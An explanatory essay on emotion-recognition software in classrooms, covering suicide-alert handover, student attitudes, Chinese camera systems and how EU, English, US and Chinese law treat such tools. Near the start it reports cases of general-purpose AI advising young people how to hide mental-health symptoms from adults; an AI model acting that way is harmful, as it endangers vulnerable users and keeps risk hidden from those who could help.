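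Other research supports this. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* cites a Stanford study which concluded that language models cannot safely replace mental health professionals because they express stigma and respond inappropriately. MacPhee and Sgaier, in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, mention documented cases of general-purpose AI advising young people on how to hide symptoms from adults. This is the opposite of a handover, because the software had information about the symptoms and helped keep it from anyone who could act.

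Having a person reply adds little if that person accepts the AI's suggested reply without thinking. The assessors warned that Sonar's coaches could come to rely too heavily on these suggestions, especially without proper training.

### What a school has to arrange first

A teacher who gets an alert about boredom can glance at the student and decide to leave her alone. If the alert is about suicide, someone with clinical training has to assess how serious the risk is before anyone decides to leave the student alone. The teacher's role is to stay with the student until that person arrives. Quinn Therapeutic, a research system for high schools, follows this division by giving its risk estimates to clinicians. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* explains that the clinicians can also read the social media posts behind each estimate,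 much as teachers using Lumilo could open a student's errors.

Such staff are scarce, which is one reason schools buy the software. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators turning to technology because they lack money and people. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told AP that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". If each of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts took 20 minutes to check, one person would need 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, and would spend roughly two-thirds of that time on non-issues.

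A school also needs time limits. A busy teacher can safely miss an alert about boredom, but an alert about suicide has to go to someone else if the first person doesn't reply. A workable rule might give the counsellor 15 minutes to acknowledge a severe alert before it goes to a deputy, and then to whoever is on call. Phillips saw her alert in the evening, but she could have missed it if her phone had been off.

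Students need to know the limits of confidentiality before they confide in anyone. Phillips tells them that the chats are confidential until they can't be. Alongside tells them that it keeps conversations private unless they describe a risk of harm, abuse or harassment. In the 2024 study, if a student reported on a questionnaire that she had thought about harming herself, the system matched her user ID to her name and notified the school. Students might not expect that from a survey, so someone should tell them before they fill it in. With software that runs in the background, students may not know that anyone could read what they write. RAND recommends informing both students and their caregivers.

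Nights and holidays are harder to cover, because the software keeps running when the school is closed. Gaggle sells a service called AfterHours, in which its own staff assess urgent alerts and ring a parent if a student seems to be in immediate danger. School staff hear about the alert on the next school day. That may be soon enough for an alert on a Tuesday night, but if one comes on the first day of the summer holidays, they could hear about it two months later. Someone at the school, or at a local health service that has agreed to take over, has to be reachable until the school reopens.

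Ringing the parents can also be a mistake. One student whom software flagged in Vancouver was a gay teenager who had written in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents. A stranger at a company who read the diary to those parents over the phone might put him in more danger. His counsellor might know to ring an aunt instead, but the company would have to reach the counsellor that night.

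## Does involving a teacher answer the objection to being watched?

Involving a teacher answers only part of the objection. A teacher can correct a mistaken reading and respond kindly to a correct one, but by then software has already examined the student's face and an adult has seen the result. When researchers asked 132 Australian university students to imagine such systems, the students were more uncomfortable with the idea of a visit from a teacher than with a hint on the screen. Limits on what the software reads, who sees the results and how long they are kept address the objection more directly, though each still leaves some of the harm.

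### What the objection claims

People who object to constant emotional monitoring think it harms students when software reads their emotions, and again when somebody sees the reading. A teacher's follow-up comes later, so it can't undo either harm, even if it helps the student.

Most readings don't lead to any follow-up. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, about 247 of the 300 readings in a lesson triggered no alert, so even a perfect teacher could not make up for them.

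Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection either. If a student wants to keep her feelings to herself, an accurate detector is worse for her than an inaccurate one. McStay argues that even with improved methods, reading children's emotions in school conflicts with their need for "mental and emotional reserve".

The objection combines several harms, and a teacher can do more about some than others.

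A student loses *privacy* when she no longer controls who knows what she feels, whether or not she notices. *Camera Above the Classroom*, in the Shanghai-based magazine Sixth Tone, describes a Beijing secondary school with more than 3,000 students, where a camera classified each student's behaviour once a second. The school hadn't told the students. When one boy explained the system to his classmates, another said, "I want to smash it." It can't have put much pressure on students who didn't know what it did, but they still felt wronged when they found out. Involving a teacher can't restore this kind of privacy, because the teacher is one more person who knows what the student feels.

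*Pressure to perform* affects students who know or suspect that a system is monitoring their emotions. They may try to look interested, which takes effort they could have spent on the lesson. McStay, again drawing on ARTICLE 19's report, says Chinese students feigned interest to get rewards from the system. A teacher known to be fair can reduce this pressure, but a student can't be sure who else will see the data.

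*Labels that stick* are readings that keep affecting how people treat a student. NDTV's *China University Faces Privacy Backlash Over AI Classroom Surveillance* describes a system that in June 2026 counted 300 instances of students lowering their heads and using their phones in one classroom. They were preparing for a group discussion, but one of them was labeled with "attention disorder". A teacher who had set the discussion would know why the students were on their phones and could help a great deal, but only by seeing the label before it goes into a file.

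The last harm is *use for grades or discipline*. A teacher can refuse to use readings this way, but teachers also give the grades.

### What students say

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, tested separately how students react to having their gaze or emotions read and to being offered help. Their 132 participants watched six short videos of mocked-up learning software. In two videos, the software offered either a hint or a message that a teacher would soon come over, with no mention of sensing. In the other four, a camera tracked the student's gaze or read emotions from her face before the software offered one of the same two kinds of help. After each video, participants rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

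| Statement (shortened) | Hint, no sensing mentioned | Teacher, no sensing mentioned | Hint, with sensing | Teacher, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is uncomfortable to think that my progress is observed | 2.56 | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.55 |
| I feel anxious about using the system | 2.22 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 4.50 |
| I would have complete control of my learning | 3.59 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.86 |

Sensing made students much less comfortable with either kind of help. A visit from the teacher also made them less comfortable, with or without sensing. Passing a sensor reading to a teacher, the combination that supporters of follow-up recommend, scored worst on all three statements. Whether the camera tracked gaze or emotions made no significant difference.

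The students' comments help explain the ratings. Seventy-eight of the 132 students wrote about anxiety or discomfort at constant monitoring, and 25 about embarrassment or being judged by others. One wrote that having to "act and force myself to look more attentive" would be distracting. An autistic student expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and eye contact. Several objected mainly to the system calling a teacher without asking them first.

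Han and colleagues also gave students every pair of six concerns and asked which of the two worried them more. Having no say in whether and how the technology is used was chosen in about 78% of its comparisons, and having no control over private information in 70%. None of the other four, which included inaccurate readings and unfair treatment, was chosen in more than 41%. In separate ratings, students worried more about other people, including teachers, learning their emotional states than about a data breach, which is a problem for proposals to use a teacher as the safeguard.

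There are several reasons not to take the ratings at face value:

- The students imagined using the systems and never did so. Some might have got used to them, or disliked them more.
- The videos without sensing always came first, so students could easily see what had changed and may have exaggerated their reaction to it.
- Some statements assumed that the system observed the student, even for the videos that didn't mention sensing.
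- All the participants were adults, who may expect more independence than schoolchildren do.

The teacher in the videos also had no chance to use judgement. The software announced a visit as soon as it classified the student as struggling, whereas a teacher with a private display can look across the room first and decide to leave her alone. That would avoid much of the embarrassment, but it wouldn't help students who don't want the teacher to know how they feel.

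An earlier study found students much more willing to be monitored. Corza-Vargas, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *Students’ Ethical, Privacy, Design, and Cultural Perspectives on Visualizing Cognitive-Affective States*, interviewed 12 computer science students on an online degree at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and included sketching a display of students' feelings. Nine students said they would be comfortable with monitoring, two were neutral and one was uncomfortable. Eleven thought it could be useful for teachers to see students' cognitive and emotional states, and the twelfth said "maybe".

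Even so, three of the 12 worried that teachers would prejudge students. One thought some teachers might react badly to learning that students were apathetic at a certain time of day. Seven had no privacy concerns, as long as someone explained the purpose clearly and everyone kept to it.

Participants in the two studies answered different questions. The Mexican students rated monitoring "for the purpose of evaluating the classroom atmosphere", and nobody suggested that a teacher would come to their desk. They were also taking classes online, where eight said their teachers generally didn't recognise or respond to their feelings, so they had more to gain. Computer science students may be unusually relaxed about such software, and people may be more polite to an interviewer than in an anonymous survey. With 12 students from one faculty, the study can't show how common their views are, but it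 does show that some students would welcome a teacher knowing more. The Norwegian students who had worn sensors were in between, on average mildly uneasy about a teacher seeing their feelings.

### When the data get another use

In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China installed cameras above its blackboards. IAPP's *Facial-recognition technology used to monitor student engagement in Chinese school* reports that the system sent live attentiveness scores to the teacher, and that the vice-principal said it was meant to improve interactions between students and teachers. The principal compared it to giving teachers an assistant. The Express Tribune's *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* reports that the school also defended the system by saying it collected only students' facial expressions and information about their behaviour. But a student who objects to being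 read is objecting to the collection of that very information.

According to Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019), the school's system recognised six kinds of behaviour, such as reading and lying on the desk, and seven facial expressions. It used these to score each student and showed the scores on a screen on the classroom wall. A large screen in the hallway showed each class's overall attention so that the whole school could compare classes.

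One student said he and his classmates didn't dare nap or even yawn for fear of a penalty. They concentrated on staying awake until the lesson ended, and then "we all collapse on the desks, sleeping". The school later stopped scoring expressions and deducted points only for lying on the desk. This account relies on a few anonymous students, and the public scores may have been part of the plan from the start. If so, the system was always meant to do more than inform a teacher.

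Nanjing University had a similar dispute in November 2026. It had spent more than 31 million yuan (about $4.5 million) on equipment for 113 classrooms. *No more 'heads-up' tracking*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the tender documents specified face recognition, automatic headcounts and a measure of how often students looked up. This head-up rate measures posture, not emotion, but the university could have used it in the same way as an engagement reading.

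The trouble began when students received a notice that the system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. A screenshot then circulated, showing camera footage beside figures for lateness, attendance and raised heads. A teacher reportedly told a class that the attendance data would directly affect their marks and that they could even lose their exam results. NDTV reports that the university linked the head-up rate to marks, but according to the Chinese reports, the teacher's warning was about attendance.

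On 4 November the university denied any link with marks and said the system no longer calculated the head-up rate. *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (财新网), confirms both points and adds that several other universities have brought in similar systems. The university also said it didn't collect biometric data or recognise faces "without authorization", which leaves open who could authorise it.

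Nanjing University appears to have kept the attendance count. The university said it planned to try out automatic attendance counts to support teaching reform and course development, 王 (2026) reported in *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* for the Chinese news site The Paper. It described the classroom upgrade as a way to stream lessons, connect its campuses and let students replay lectures. An unnamed employee said the data were more for assessing teachers than for monitoring students, according to UA.News' *Nanjing University stops calculating student attention indicator*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post.

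If the reports are right, the threat to use the data for marks came from a teacher, while the university said that no such policy existed. Anyone who decides what to do with a reading can use it to punish a student. To protect students, a rule has to forbid this, students have to know about the rule and believe it, and someone has to check that teachers follow it.

### Care and control

Teachers may use the same data both to care for students and to control them. *Data Work in Education* (2021), by Alex Jiahong Lu and three colleagues, found both uses in interviews with 20 teachers of kindergarten to eighth grade who tracked students' behaviour with software. The teachers also felt that parents, administrators and students were watching them through the data. Some altered the records to look professional while still treating a child as they thought right.

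The interviews were about behaviour that teachers helped to record, not emotions that a camera estimated. Teachers can soften a record by leaving out an incident, but they may be unable to do that when software creates the record automatically. If the Nanjing employee is right about assessing teachers, a lecturer there would have had a personal reason to want students to keep their heads up, whether or not they were learning.

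Hanwang Education's Class Care System, used in several Chinese schools including the one in Beijing, combined care and control in its design. The company's general manager, Zhang Haopeng, told Sixth Tone that teachers pay most attention to the smartest and the naughtiest students, and that the system was built to care for the average ones they often ignore. Its app also showed teachers and parents a weekly score for every student, with a red or green arrow for whether the score had risen or fallen. According to one student's report, he had spent 94.08% of class time focusing, against an average of 84.64%, but had answered only one question in English. Zhang concluded that "maybe his parents and teacher should do something".

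That might mean a gentle conversation or an argument at dinner. When the reporter asked Zhang what students thought of the system, he said, "They hate it." At one school, students had unplugged the cameras before their final exams.

### Don't teachers read faces anyway?

A teacher can see a girl frown over her fraction problems, and nobody thinks he needs her permission to look. Students have never been able to hide all their feelings from their teachers. If it is acceptable for a teacher to notice a frown, defenders of emotion recognition can ask why it is wrong for software to direct him to a face he could see for himself.

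This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a teacher shouldn't know what students feel at all. But software records more than a teacher notices and keeps more of it. Hanwang's camera took a picture every second, or 2,400 in a 40-minute lesson, and the system kept the resulting scores at least until the weekly report. No teacher looks at each of thirty students that often, and teachers soon forget most of what they see.

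Students can also tell when a person is watching, and can then compose themselves or look back. A teacher at the Beijing school said that students noticed right away when a colleague looked through the window in the back door. Students can't tell when a camera is reading them, so they have to behave as if it always is. Hu Lin, a law professor whom Sixth Tone interviewed, compares this to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. Zhang answered that nobody can pretend to listen for eight hours a day, and that pretending may become a real habit. That may happen with listening, but a student who learns to hide boredom or distress is harder for everyone to help.

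The comparison with a teacher's ordinary looking is even weaker for online lessons. Some of the Mexican students kept their cameras off, so a teacher couldn't see their faces. Detection there would give the teacher information that some students had chosen to withhold.

### Don't quiet students need it?

As Zhang says, teachers overlook quiet students. Alerts can redirect a teacher's attention, as they did in the Lumilo experiment. For a student who has been lost for weeks and told nobody, getting help may well be worth some loss of privacy.

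But Lumilo's alerts came from logs of students' work, so a school that wants to find students who are stuck can get much of the benefit without cameras. Han and colleagues' participants worried more about losing control over their learning than about going without help. However, the students who would benefit most may not know it, and people who take paid online surveys may not be the ones who are struggling. The need to help quiet students is a reason to accept some monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitoring is harmless.

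### Ways to reduce the harm

*Consent* directly addresses what worried the Australian students most, provided that they can refuse without being penalised, which is hard to arrange in a school. Hu Lin points out that schools have the power to evaluate, punish and expel, so parents are unlikely to risk a child's future by objecting. A refusal is also hard to carry out when one camera covers the room, because the software may have to recognise a student's face to leave her out.

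Consent depends on honest information too. Zhang told Sixth Tone that schools couldn't use his system without students' agreement. A technician at his company said it only advised schools to ask, and the Beijing school hadn't. When a school does ask, students agree to a particular purpose, as the Mexican students insisted, so any new use of the data needs a new request.

*Class-level displays* show only a total, such as how many students seem confused. One of the Mexican students suggested this, and it makes it much harder to label or punish an individual. But the software still has to read every face to calculate the total. McStay argues that groups can have a claim to privacy as well as individuals, and that students may still feel "always-on". Totals can also create pressure, as the Hangzhou hallway screen shows. When a school ranks classes by attention, students may blame a classmate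 who yawns.

*Deletion* limits labels and later uses. Another of the Mexican students proposed that each class should be "a fresh start", with the data disappearing when the video call ends. That would prevent a bad October from affecting a report in June. It wouldn't reduce pressure during the lesson, and the teacher would still remember some of what he saw. People can also keep copies. Nanjing University said the picture that caused so much trouble in November was a personal screenshot that somebody took in May while supervising online teaching at another campus. Deleting the system's own records wouldn't have removed it.

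Setting requirements for teachers who see the data may also help. Two of the Mexican students wanted teachers to take a course on the ethics of using it, and one wanted them to pass a psychological test first. Training could discourage teachers from prejudging students, but a student can't tell whether it has worked on the teacher who marks her essays.

*Student-started signals* best answer the objection to being watched, because the student decides whether an adult hears about her. Several Lumilo teachers proposed a private button, which removes the objection completely because no software estimates anything. But the button can't help a student who never presses it.

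One compromise is for the software to tell only the student that she may be stuck and let her choose what happens next. A participant in Han and colleagues' study described almost exactly this, a hint the student could accept or ignore, and the researchers also recommend a private channel before any teacher gets involved. But if a camera triggers the prompt, much of the discomfort is likely to remain, since even the on-screen hint scored 4.11 once students knew about the sensing, compared with 2.56 when the videos didn't mention it. A prompt based on clicks and errors might get a reaction closer to the lower score, although Han and colleagues didn't tell students how the software knew they were struggling, and some might dislike log-based detection too if it were explained.

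The girl working on fraction problems could get the prompt after her second wrong answer and a long pause. It would let her choose a hint, a visit from the teacher or being left alone. If she chooses the visit, the teacher learns which problem she wants help with, but gets no information about her face. If she needs help but chooses to be left alone, the software can't detect this, and she depends on the teacher looking round the room and noticing.

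## What does the law permit?

In the European Union, a school may not use software to infer students' feelings from their faces, voices or bodies, even if the software only alerts a teacher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as not covering software that works from students' answers or the words they write. England's education department expects AI products to look for signs of distress and refer students to people. American states and China mostly regulate the collection of biometric data or the use of chatbots for therapy.

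### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is meant for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the company that sells the system and the school that uses it.

That wording applies regardless of who receives the result or what happens next. If a camera system classifies the girl with the fraction problems as frustrated, the school has broken the rule whether a cartoon tutor consoles her, a teacher walks over or nobody does anything. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise describes the banned systems by their purpose of detecting people's emotional state.

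The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give a school's use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice. The Commission makes no exception for systems that leave the response to a teacher. It explains the ban partly by doubts about the science and partly by the imbalance of power in schools and workplaces. A teacher has power over the students whose work he marks, so sending him the readings doesn't remove the reason for the ban.

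The Commission allows some training uses. Trainee actors or teachers may practise with emotion recognition in a role-play if the results can't affect their evaluation or certification. A call centre may use it to train staff if the results never reach the human resources department and don't affect anyone's job. In both examples, people are protected because the results are kept from those who judge their performance, whereas a classroom alert sends a student's results directly to the teacher, who judges the student's work.

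These training examples have no obvious basis in Article 5, which mentions only medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A school that relies on the examples therefore takes some legal risk.

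### Faces, clicks and words

The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, so the Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current text, defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

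The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law, which requires that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A camera system can therefore fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in education even if it never matches a face to a name. The Commission also counts gait, eye movements, heartbeats and the way a person types as biometric data.

The Commission says the ban doesn't cover software that analyses the tone of a written article, because it doesn't use biometric data. The same reasoning should apply to the content of a student's messages to a chatbot.

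Most log-based detection should also fall outside the ban, although the Commission gives no example of it. Wrong answers and hint requests show what a student did in the software, not how her body moved. A detector that also used her typing rhythm, or how hard she pressed the mouse, would probably fall under the ban. Her forty-second pause is less clear because it also involves timing, but it measures a gap in her work rather than a pattern of movement, so it probably wouldn't make a maths program illegal on its own.

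The distinction between biometric and other detection depends on the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(f). If the Court of Justice applied the article without the biometric limit, the ban could also cover log-based and text-based detection of emotions in schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by contrast, argues that the ban is narrower than the definition of an emotion recognition system. For example, the definition covers "emotions or intentions", while Article 5 mentions only emotions. The Commission applies the ban to both emotions and intentions.

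#### Boredom, tiredness and a frown

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Its examples include boredom, anxiety, interest and attention, so a company can't avoid the ban by calling its product an engagement monitor. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Software may therefore report that a student is tired but not that she is bored, even though drooping eyelids might be a sign of either.

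Software may also detect an expression or movement, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. It may record that someone is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to check whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but not to find out whether they are anxious. A tutor like GazeTutor could probably repeat a passage because a student had looked away from the screen, but according to the Commission, it may not infer that she has lost interest.

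Because of this distinction, the division of work between software and teacher might matter legally in only one case, where a display shows the word "frowning" and leaves the teacher to decide what the frown means. The software would then be closer to Yamamoto Ravenor's magnifying glass than to her translator. But the Commission says the ban covers expressions when they are used to identify or infer emotions, and it doesn't discuss systems that leave this step to a person. A supplier that advertised the display as a way to find frustrated students would have a weak case, because under the Act sales material helps determine what a system is for.

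Showing only a total for the class doesn't avoid the ban if the software reads each face first. The Commission accepts that a system which measures the general noise and mood in a place doesn't infer any individual's emotions. It treats a count of angry faces in a crowd differently. It says such counts normally fall outside the ban only because the crowd isn't at work or in school, so a count in a classroom wouldn't be exempt on that ground.

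#### At home and in research

The ban covers public and private educational institutions at every level, online and in person, and applies to applicants as well as students. It doesn't cover every educational app. For example, an adult may choose to use a language app that reads her face, but her college may not require her to use it.

If the girl's parents bought a maths tutor with a webcam for use at home, it could therefore legally read her frown, provided it met the Act's other rules. Her school couldn't require the same tutor with that feature. In school, a system like MathBuddy, which reads both text and faces, would probably have to work with the camera off.

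Researchers have more freedom, because the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that wants to test a future product in a classroom can't count on the same freedom, because the separate exemption for testing products before they go on sale excludes tests in real-world conditions.

### What counts as medical or safety

The European Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices and excludes monitoring of general wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning. Even a system intended to detect depression in students would remain banned. This seriously limits schools that hope to use cameras to find students who are struggling silently.

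"Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. The Commission would allow an employer to measure stress or poor concentration where either creates a specific danger, for example when someone is operating dangerous machinery. A vocational school might make the same case for students using an industrial saw, but not for students writing essays.

A use that qualifies must still be strictly necessary, with limits on how long it lasts and how many people it covers. The school must ask whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose, and it may not use the data for anything else. For example, an emotion reading collected to keep a student safe couldn't go into a report on her attitude to work.

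The hardest case is a system that analyzes students' voices for signs of suicide risk. Preventing a suicide protects life, yet the Commission excludes systems that detect depression. A school would have a better argument for a short-term measure for one student in known danger than for screening everyone, but the guidelines give no guidance on how a court should decide between these aims.

### Where the law relies on human oversight

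For AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk but permits, a human check is one of the main safeguards. Under Article 14, suppliers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remember that they may trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse it
- stop the system

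Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the principle of follow-up by a teacher. But a supplier can meet Article 14 without ensuring that teachers use their oversight powers well. The Norwegian teacher was free to disregard the dashboard but followed it, giving students feedback even though they denied being disengaged.

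Emotion recognition that is exempt from the ban, for example because it has a medical purpose, is high-risk and therefore also requires human oversight. Adding human oversight to a banned system does not make it legal.

A log-based alert doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act because it uses no biometric data. The Act separately treats some educational software as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes and use them to steer a student's learning. A tutor that assesses mastery and picks the next problem may fall into this category. A simple frustration alert may not, in which case the Act wouldn't require a teacher's involvement and the software could respond to the student automatically.

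#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It didn't change the ban on inferring emotions or Article 14, but it postponed the date from which suppliers have to comply with Article 14.

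| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and the listed educational uses, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

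Other high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 have to meet the duties only if their design changes significantly. State schools probably count as public authorities, so they could use older software without these safeguards until 2030. A private school might be able to do so for longer. These delays don't affect the ban.

The Omnibus also weakened the rule on training. Suppliers and users of AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. This affects follow-up, because a teacher who doesn't know that most alerts may be wrong can't weigh them properly. Article 26 still has a stricter competence requirement, but it covers only high-risk systems and starts in December 2027.

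### Four tools in an EU school

| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that flags boredom to a teacher | Banned | It infers an emotion from the face |
| Log-based frustration alert | Permitted, on the Commission's reading | It uses answers and hint requests, which aren't biometric |
| Wristband for a student with a medical need | Uncertain | The answer depends on what it infers and why |
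| Chatbot that reports distress to staff | Permitted, on the Commission's reading, if it analyses only written words | The content of text isn't biometric |

The wristband could fall into any of the three groups. If it detects epileptic seizures, it probably reads a physical state and not an emotion, so the ban doesn't apply. If it is a certified medical device that one student's doctor has recommended to warn of panic attacks, the school has a good case for the medical exception. If the school gives wristbands to everyone on its special needs register to track their stress, it is almost certainly breaking the law.

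The Commission gives help for students with autism as an example of medical use. According to a footnote, such systems could help these students understand what other people feel. The example therefore gives much less support to a wristband that shows a teacher what an autistic student feels.

If the chatbot analysed the student's tone of voice, the school would then have to rely on the safety exception. Transcribing her speech and analysing only the words should be legally safer, although the Commission doesn't discuss this.

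### Fines and other ways to enforce the rules

National authorities enforce the ban in most cases, but the EU's AI Office supervises many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same supplier. Under Article 99 of the Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the company that supplies an illegal camera may risk a much larger fine than the state school that installs it.

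A system outside the ban can still be illegal under other laws, including data protection law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. In 2019, before the AI Act, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) under data protection law after a secondary school in Skellefteå tested face recognition on 22 students for a few weeks to record attendance. The students had agreed, but the authority held that their consent wasn't valid because they depended on the school. The case wasn't about emotions, but a school that relied on students' consent for log-based alerts could face the same objection.

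### England's standards on distress

The UK has no equivalent of the EU ban. For England, the Department for Education publishes *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards that it expanded on 19 January 2026. They ask suppliers to make sure that AI products for students detect distress. The signs include:

- negative emotional cues in language or behaviour
- mentions of suicide or self-harm
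- phrases such as "no one will help"
- a sudden rise in requests for help
- more use at night
- repeated refusal to end a session

Under the standards, a product that detects distress should respond in steps, such as pointing the student to suitable support pages and alerting the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Its reply should always direct the student to human help, such as a teacher, a relative, a friend or a crisis service. The supplier has to confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product goes live and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time. The standards don't specify the time limit, how many false alarms are acceptable or who should respond when the lead is on holiday.

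The department also says that a chatbot shouldn't invite students to talk about their feelings, use a character that seems like a person, or write phrases such as "I think" except in a short role-play that serves the lesson. Its response to distress should be "non-validating", meaning it shouldn't endorse what the student says about herself. The Alongside chatbot, with its llama character and sympathetic remarks, would need substantial changes to meet these standards.

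England comes closer than the EU to requiring a person to follow up, at least for serious distress, but its standards also call for a good deal of monitoring. Products should report each student's level of emotional engagement to teachers, without revealing what the student wrote, and report signs of emotional dependence to the safeguarding lead. A student who objects to being watched may find this monitoring harder to accept than an occasional alert.

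*Generative AI product safety standards* (2025) is guidance aimed mainly at suppliers, and says only that schools may find it helpful. It covers generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a camera that classifies faces without generating anything, though data protection law still does. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 also requires schools in England and Wales to get a parent's written consent before using a child's biometric data to identify the child, who can refuse even if the parent agrees. But the Act concerns identification, so it may not cover a camera that estimates only boredom.

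### American states

Many American biometric laws focus on identifying people, which leaves a gap for emotion recognition that doesn't identify anyone. Illinois requires school districts to get a parent's written permission before collecting a student's biometric information, and to use it only for identification or preventing fraud. Florida has banned schools from collecting students' biometric information since 2014, but its definition refers to characteristics used to identify a person. New York's education department banned face recognition in schools in 2023, and its definition is also based on identity.

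A system that estimates emotions might avoid these laws by never recognising a face. It could still attach a name to each reading, because the student has logged in to her laptop. The EU's definition of biometric data closes this gap by dropping the requirement that the data identify anyone.

State laws on AI therapy are more direct. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, for some other support. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own, or "detect emotions or mental states". As in the EU, the ban on detecting emotions applies even when a qualified person receives the results.

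The Illinois law bans chatbots that present themselves as therapists, but it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot that teaches breathing exercises and alerts a counsellor to mentions of suicide could therefore probably comply. The rules for therapists may also not cover school staff who aren't licensed to give therapy, so a teacher who uses frustration alerts is unlikely to be breaking them.

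A 2025 Nevada law bars public schools from using AI to do the student mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A tool that only passes a worrying message to the counsellor seems easier to defend under this law than one that counsels the student. State legislatures are changing these rules quickly, so a school should check the current text before it buys a tool.

### China

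China's main safeguards concern how organisations collect personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data, and all personal data about children under 14, as sensitive. A school may process such data only for a specific purpose and out of real necessity, and it needs the consent of a parent or guardian if the child is under 14. The law also restricts cameras and identification equipment in public places to what public security requires, although it is debatable whether a classroom counts as a public place.

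Rules on face recognition that took effect in June 2025 also require a risk assessment beforehand and ban the equipment in places such as toilets and changing rooms. They define face recognition as identifying individuals, so they may not cover emotion estimates that don't involve identification, as in the American states. In 2019 an education ministry official said the ministry would restrict and regulate face recognition in schools, and urged schools to collect as little student data as possible.

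The ministry's 2025 guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools come closer to keeping a teacher in charge. They tell teachers not to let AI replace them in their central teaching role, and bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own. However, the guidelines address tools that produce text or images, not cameras that score attention.

It is therefore hard to say whether the data protection law covers a measure like Nanjing University's head-up rate. The law applies if the system links the rate to named students. If the system stores only a percentage for the room, that percentage may not count as personal data, although the cameras still have to film everyone to calculate it.
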